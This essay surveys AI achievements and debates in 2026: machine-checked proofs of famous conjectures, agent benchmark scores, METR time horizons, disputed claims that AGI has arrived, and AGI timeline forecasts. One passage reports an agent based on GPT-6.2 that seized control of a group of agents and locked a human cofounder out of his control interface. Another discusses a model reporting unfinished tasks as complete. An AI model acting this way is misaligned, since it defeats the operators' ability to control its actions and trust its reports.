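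*J-Space* concludes that the result does not settle the separate question of whether Claude experiences anything. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory and who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) in response. Someone who thinks consciousness requires only a workspace will find the result important, but Searle would not, because a workspace made of software is still a program.

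### Where the disagreement stands

In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Experiments since then have not settled the question, partly because the two sides disagree about whether experiments can settle it.

Bender and Melanie Mitchell are both prominent sceptics, but for different reasons. Bender and Koller argue that a text-only model lacks meaning because of what its training leaves out, so a better score would not change Bender's mind. Mitchell, a co-author of *PotARCin* and the 2025 ConceptARC study, tests whether a model can use an idea in all the ways a person could, and a future model could pass. She and her colleagues also accept that an unfamiliar way of reasoning can be useful, for instance in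 finding patterns in proteins that people have missed. They want models to share human concepts mainly so that the models can cope with new situations and people can work with them.

Other researchers doubt that understanding is a single thing that a system either has or lacks. A person may be able to ride a bicycle without being able to explain why it stays upright, or the reverse. In 2025 the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed three kinds of understanding that researchers could look for inside a language model. The first is connecting different forms of the same thing, as when a model links the word "Paris" with a description of the city. The second is keeping track of a changing situation, as the Othello network did. The third is finding a principle that replaces many separate facts, as a network did when it learned to add by combining rotations.

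This approach fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no. The orbit model tracked the planets without finding the principle behind their motion, and GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme that it could not follow. The approach also allows for degrees, since a model may apply a principle in half the cases where a person would. Scaling and better training can improve one kind of understanding more than another. For example, in Mancoridis's tests, o3-mini hardly ever contradicted its own examples but rejected or misgraded about a third of its own answers to related exam questions.

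## What systems did in 2026 and the claims that AGI has arrived

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, while the best models still failed a large share of ordinary office tasks. That September, leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia said AGI had arrived. Their critics disputed both what the systems could do and what the term should mean.

### Proofs that a computer can check

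One advantage of testing a model on unsolved problems rather than benchmark questions is that the answers can't be in its training data. In mathematics, a computer can also check the work. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the ones before. This establishes that the code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. A reader may also learn nothing from the code about why the statement is true.

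The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether these equations can break down, for instance by predicting infinite speed at some point. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American counted this as the second Millennium problem solved. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still counted only one as solved, the Poincaré conjecture.

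Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted papers about related fluid equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning which method they were using, and OpenAI denied it. If he is right, the result is weaker evidence that the model can find an approach, though the model still had to carry it out.

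The machine check on this result also doesn't show whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This can happen because an AI that translates a proof into Lean may prove the theorem in another way.

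On 6 October OpenAI released more results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 and reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximations current methods give is computationally intractable. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction, which was unlike the ones she knew, as "some alien craziness". The construction's unfamiliarity is some evidence that the model did more than rearrange known methods.

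Quanta Magazine counted 377 such results and reported that most came from a single prompt. A list of successes does not give a success rate because it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

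and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The places where it equals zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann proposed that, apart from a well-understood set, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, or within 1/2 of Riemann's line. By November 2026 AI had reduced that distance to 3/8, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. On the evening of 19 November, someone at a dinner asked him whether a full proof by AI was still several years away. He woke the next morning to news of one.

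Alpöge had posted a four-page statement on his website, together with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. He said that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved both the hypothesis and a broader version of it. According to Hindustan Times, he started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how long the series had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. The work took months of expert guidance, so it is evidence of what a very good mathematician and a model can do together.

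Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, if the code had redefined the zeta function to have no zeros, the theorem would have been trivially true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted for Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. They also confirmed that the code compiled, and ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 modules that compiled without an error and rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

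Human review is much further behind. Alpöge said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he had inflated the length as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. On 25 November a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, with a more readable version of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version by machine and has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas with help from three AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that several intermediate results still lack proofs that people can readily follow. Two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported around the start of December that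 nobody had completed an independent human review.

The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers awarding a prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Landymore reports that Alpöge's announcement also forced the release, a year earlier than planned, of a proof written without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, by Alessandro Masullo, the same day. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

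### The permanent and matrix multiplication

On 23 November Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI published its own about six hours later. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger grids both are sums of many more products, over six billion for a 13-by-13 grid. Mathematicians know shortcuts for calculating the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size $n$. The conjecture is usually written VP ≠ VNP, after the two classes of problem involved.

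Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains how the two results differ. Anthropic's says that the number of operations is at least about

$$e^{\,c\,(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c\,(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the expression eventually overtakes $n^2$, $n^{10}$ and every other fixed power, though it does so very slowly. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations, so the true difficulty may be far greater than either proof shows.

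NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying, "No human mathematician has checked the proof". Neither proof settles the more famous question of whether P equals NP, of which VP versus VNP is an algebraic counterpart.

A day later OpenAI claimed to have determined how fast matrices, or grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ multiplications for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and since 1969 researchers had been finding methods with smaller exponents. OpenAI put the smallest possible exponent at 9/4. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that means roughly 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors, which may be large enough to make the method useless in practice. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that the model could prove any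 lower limit above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP.

Many of the late-November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, according to Root.cz (2026). They are therefore weaker evidence of breadth than the same number of unrelated results would be, but better evidence that the models can develop a new tool and reuse it.

| Result | Announced in 2026 by | Machine checking | Review by mathematicians |
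|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | OpenAI, September | Lean proof, which differs from the written one | Still open to scrutiny on 10 September |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI, 6 October | Lean certificate | Just beginning on 7 October |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Passed several independent checkers | Expositions under way, no complete review |
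| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, 23 November | Both in Lean; Anthropic's passed three independent checkers | No full review on record |
| Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 | OpenAI, 24 November | Main claims in Lean | None reported |

### Work without an automatic check

Repeated failure matters less in mathematics than in most other work because Lean can check each attempted proof automatically. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in 1,000 attempts, and Lean will identify it. A payroll clerk who was right once in 1,000 attempts would be useless, because nobody could tell which payroll was right without redoing the work. Developers can also train models on large numbers of mathematical problems, since a computer can grade the answers.

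Research without such a checker gave a different result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. The agents had misjudged what counts as a good answer, an error no proof checker could have caught. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and newer models might do better.

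OpenAI reported these scores for GPT-6 Astra on tests that resemble office and computer work.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with several steps | 41.4% |

Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Standard reports that Sol scored 65.7 per cent on OSWorld and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with about 40 for Astra. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of office workers, who would also fail some of these tasks.

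The value of a 59 per cent success rate also depends on whether the system identifies its failures. If Astra attempts 100 tasks and flags the 41 it could not do, its user has 41 tasks left, but if it reports all 100 as finished, somebody has to check every task to find the failures.

The models of November did not clearly remove this weakness. thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom": it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Every, a company with a team of 30, tried it on its own work and reported that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. Nobody there who tried it switched to it. The model scored 37.6 per cent on the part of the GDPx benchmark that covers such things as asking permission before acting and protecting personal data. That was still four times the previous best, Claude Fable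 5.2's 9.3 per cent.

Other users were delighted with GPT-6.2, especially for mathematics, and one said it had finished a project he had spent two months on with another model. Opinions conflict even about the same skill. The publication Every called GPT-6.2 a step back for writing, while the journalist Kelsey Piper found Astra by far the best in a test that asked models to continue a detective novel. thezvi reports that she preferred Google's Gemini Neon for running an experiment and choosing which results to highlight. These reactions come from people who chose to post them, so they help identify kinds of failure but are a poor guide to how common each one is.

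The gains can be very large when a capable person directs the work. Eli Tyre spent 70 hours at the screen over two months building software with a Claude subscription. Fable estimated that the same software would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. This hundredfold saving of time is the model's own estimate, which nobody seems to have checked.

### Reliability and the length of a task

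METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. It calls this length the time horizon and reports it for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. In its 2025 measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had horizons of about 289 and 27 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 per cent horizon less than doubled.

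Suppose failures came only from random slips, with the same risk in every minute of work. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of $h$ would then complete a task of length $t$ with probability

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and its 80 per cent horizon would be about $0.32h$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. For Opus 4.5 it gives 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Random slips therefore can't explain the later model's failures. It must have completed some long tasks while failing some short ones, which is the jagged profile again, this time in practical work. Later models have much longer horizons, but anyone who quotes one should still give the success rate.

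If generality is the share of tasks a system can do, it depends on how often the system must succeed for a task to count. A system that succeeds at least half the time on 90 of 100 tasks may succeed 99% of the time on only 30 of them. It can therefore be used for many more tasks as an assistant whose work someone checks than as an employee working unsupervised.

Rare failures can also cause serious problems when agents act on their own. According to Sy Campos, whose company uses a group of cooperating agents, a question about an old software vulnerability set off a content filter in November and stopped the lead agent. An agent based on GPT-6.2 then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked Campos's cofounder out of the main interface he used to control it.

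### Memory and learning on the job

A 2025 experiment shows why lasting memory matters outside the laboratory. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The model offered discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed out the problem with this, the model agreed and announced it would drop the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

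That model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is far behind those of late 2026, so its loss is weak evidence of what they could earn. But fixed parameters make this kind of mistake likely, because a correction changes the model's input and not the network, while a human shopkeeper who had lost money on discounts would probably not need to be told again.

Developers can store such corrections in notes, and better notes may be enough for a rule like "no staff discounts". It is less clear that notes are enough for what a new employee learns over six months, such as which supplier's promises to trust. Training cannot cover every office in advance, so a system that cannot learn this way will fall short at many jobs, even if it starts with more knowledge than anyone there. A definition of AGI based only on what a machine can do in one sitting leaves out this kind of learning.

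### The claims

Greg Brockman made his remarks about an "AGI era" around the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and suggested that people may later credit this model with the creation of AGI. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he was impressed by Astra's ability to use a computer and described its speed as often superhuman. Speed is a fair point in its favour, but Astra still failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch material, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

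Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. But he had already said in March that he thought AGI was effectively here, so by his own account it came before Astra. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train such models, and OpenAI is a major partner. Although this commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, Huang did not define AGI, which makes his claim hard to judge independently.

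The most careful case that AGI has arrived came earlier and did not depend on Astra. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that machines already have human-level intelligence. On their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. People judge one another to be generally intelligent based on conversation and ordinary competence, and Chen and colleagues think that language models meet the same standard.

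Their argument is strong against anyone who demands that a machine never make a silly mistake. Like IQ tests, it is weaker on abilities that people can take for granted in one another. For example, a person who talks well about medicine can almost certainly remember tomorrow what you said today, but a machine that talks just as well may not.

### The replies

Gary Marcus answered Huang on his blog. According to Expansión, he objected that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, and said that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions despite real advances in areas such as programming. He argued that high scores on particular benchmarks do not show that a system is generally capable.

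The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's results on its games meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubts that anyone can settle the matter yet, because no definition is stable enough to test against. When people ask whether a machine is smarter than humans, she wants to know which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools.

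Joscha Bach objects to the vast amount of text and computing that today's models need. Musser quotes him describing a truly intelligent machine as one that would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason "much better than us". That may be a good goal for engineers, but as a condition for AGI it would exclude humans, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts.

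Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His remark appeared on 17 September, before the October release and the November proofs. The proofs count against the idea that AI systems cannot be creative in mathematics, but they don't refute what he said about Astra, because internal models that he could not have used found many of them.

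The AGI Society makes the same distinction in its 10 September comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. An internal model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The Society argues that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. This objection is weaker when a company connects its models into a single product, because the product then has all their abilities.

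The Society's table lists what each test evaluates and what is known about Astra's performance. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, the table relies on results from earlier GPT models. The wider list of proposals includes the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and tests of driving and scientific discovery. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on many of the abilities involved, so the comparison neither proves nor disproves Huang's and Brockman's claims.

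### Which disagreements are about facts

| Claim | What is in dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang: AGI is here | The definition, since neither gave one | A stated definition, then a test |
| Chen and colleagues: machines have human-level intelligence | Mostly the definition | Agreement on whether lasting memory is required |
| Marcus: Astra falls short of the usual definitions | Facts, once he names the definition | Giving Astra the tasks |
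| Walsh: Astra fails at things an eight-year-old can do | Facts | Finding such a task |
| Bach: today's models need too much data and computing | The definition, since few deny the cost | Deciding whether efficiency counts |
| Goertzel: Astra lacks a creative spark | Both | A test of creativity that he would accept |
| ARC Prize: success at its games is not AGI | The definition | Tests of the other skills that people can learn |

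Either outcome of Walsh's bet could still leave a dispute about how to define general intelligence. If somebody found a puzzle that children solve and Astra does not, Chen and colleagues could accept the result but answer that people have odd gaps in their abilities too. If nobody found one, Bach could still object that the machine had needed too much training text to reach that level.

Marcus's claim is the easiest to test, because in his reply to Huang he referred to the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Events in the autumn bear on two of them. One is converting published proofs into checkable form. This looks within reach, since Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, working largely on its own, but the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. The other is a discovery task, which requires work worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human involvement.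 Alpöge's months of guidance probably disqualify the Riemann proof, but some of OpenAI's single-prompt results might qualify if mathematicians come to value them.

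## Forecasts of when the threshold will be crossed

Forecasts of human-level AI made since 2023 run from 2028 to 2116. Forecasters usually give a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Much of the range comes from forecasters predicting different events rather than from disagreement about how fast machines would improve.

### Two questions on Metaculus

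Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events, and each question has written conditions for settling it. One question concerns the first "weakly general AI", and another concerns the first "general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* compares their conditions. Each question has four, and a single system has to meet all four.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
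|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short questions that require everyday knowledge of the world | Average 90% on the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
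| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hands |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

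Language models have been good at exam questions and short programming problems for some time, so the four-year gap between the medians probably comes from the model car and the tougher interrogation. A machine that did every office job perfectly but could not control a robot would not resolve the second question. Shane Legg would call the same machine an AGI, because his definition covers only cognitive tasks.

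Both dates have moved later. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030 in February 2025, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that forecasters once expected the weaker system in October 2025. Models improved greatly over this period, so forecasters probably didn't simply lose confidence in them.

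The question's detailed conditions are a more likely explanation. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, one trader bet against 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single "unified" system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and developers generally train their models to say that they are AIs. The SAT condition also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. If nobody runs the tests, the question could therefore stay open for years after machines have all four abilities.

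Other people worry that Metaculus's harder question is still too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance at 76 per cent that the system that resolves the question will not deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded, and the market's creator will decide the result, so the number means little. But the objection is reasonable, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to learn anything new.

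### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks, separately, when every occupation will be fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

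*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of machines automating every occupation only by 2116, 69 years later.

AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the dates were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The first survey, in 2016, had put the every-task date at 2061, so eight years of progress in AI had brought it forward by 19 years. Changing the wording from tasks to occupations made a larger difference, of 56 years.

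AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. "Every occupation" may make people picture a nurse or a judge and the obstacles to replacing one, while "every task" may make them think of short pieces of work like those machines already do. Respondents may also have considered how slowly new technology is adopted, although both questions concern only what machines could do. Whatever the cause, neither date can be taken as researchers' actual view.

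Secondhand accounts can also easily lose the distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the earlier milestone as machines that carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, and about 10 per cent did in the latest round (2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses). A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers with little interest in AI's risks had ignored the 2023 invitation. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences. Their absence may make the forecast dates later, since they have seen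 unreleased models and perhaps joined these companies because they expect rapid progress.

Analysts must make further judgements to turn the replies into one date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose a researcher gives a 5 per cent chance within 20 years and 30 per cent within 50. That person's median lies beyond any estimate they gave, so it depends on the shape of the curve. Far-off medians such as 2116 are especially sensitive to the choice of curve.

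### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI defined by a demanding standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. No person could meet this standard, because nobody excels in all of these occupations.

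In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047.

The date of 2050 is a conditional median, which leaves out the futures in which AGI does not arrive this century. To get the overall chance by a given year $t$, multiply:

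$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before } 2100)$$

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so AGI by then is less likely than not on these numbers. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional chance was 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel seem about seven years more optimistic than it is.

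The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 might think that colleagues will take five more years to acknowledge it. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after critics objected to treating predictions of other people's judgements as probabilities of the events.

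Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) acknowledged this after AI reached that level. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the current panel's first report, reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the Riemann proof survives review, AI will have done so about a year after that forecast.

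In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed.

The 2050 forecast may be too late as well. But all of these surprises came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work, whereas the panel's AGI has to excel in every non-physical occupation. The same forecasters could be too cautious about proofs and still be about right on when AI will master the last few professions. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

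### Two founders of DeepMind

In 2011, Shane Legg forecast on his blog that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. He repeated the forecast in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). He stood by it in March 2024, and by AGI he meant a system that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can do, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). By December 2025 he was applying the forecast to "minimal AGI". He expected full AGI, which would cover even exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with 50 per cent for minimal AGI by 2028. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI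 capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* adds that he called the claims from Nvidia and OpenAI executives premature.

Repeating a forecast for fifteen years is not the same as never changing one's mind. Suppose that in 2011 Legg had spread his 50 per cent evenly over the 17 years from 2012 to 2028. By the end of 2025, 14 of those years had passed without AGI, and the chance for the remaining three should have fallen:

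$$\frac{0.5 \times \frac{3}{17}}{0.5 \times \frac{3}{17} + 0.5} = 0.15$$

Because he kept his forecast at 50 per cent, he must either have become much more optimistic about the near future or have always placed most of the probability late in the period. Both are reasonable, but one outcome cannot show whether a 50 per cent forecast was good.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, moved his forecast earlier during 2026. At Davos in January, he said AGI was five to ten years away. He defined it as a system with the physical skill of elite athletes and all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity to produce a theory like Einstein's or a new genre of art. About five months later, at Stanford, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Gary Marcus quotes both statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and sides with the earlier one. He shares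 Hassabis's January definition and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

In October Hassabis moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029, about five years earlier than the range he had given nine months before, and told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) cites the progress of autonomous agents as part of the reason. It also reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and economists pay attention. If he still means the machine he described at Davos, he expects a robot with an athlete's control of its body within about three years.

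Legg and Hassabis are forecasting different machines, although they now seem to agree on 2028. Hassabis's AGI resembles Legg's full AGI, which Legg estimates will arrive between about 2031 and 2034. Their forecasts for similar machines are therefore two to six years apart.

### Extrapolating to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, breaks the path to AGI into milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later one, which the group treats as AGI, is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

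The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over programming in 2027. By January 2026 the group expected this in the early 2030s, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

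In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead explained the group's favourite method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If $u$ is the uplift today, $U$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the waiting time is

$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

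Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. These estimates put the date about 21 months away (5 × log₂ 19), in roughly May 2028. Nobody knows these inputs well, and changing one of them moves the date considerably.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 | November 2027 |
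| Uplift today of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, the bottom of that range | 44 | April 2030 |

Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own numbers are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

The group also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons. It now trusts time horizons less, because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. All three methods give Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he finds striking. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

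These forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government limit or a voluntary pause would make the real dates later. Their first milestone is the automation of programming. Getting from that to an AI that beats the top experts at everything depends on how much automated programmers speed up research, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

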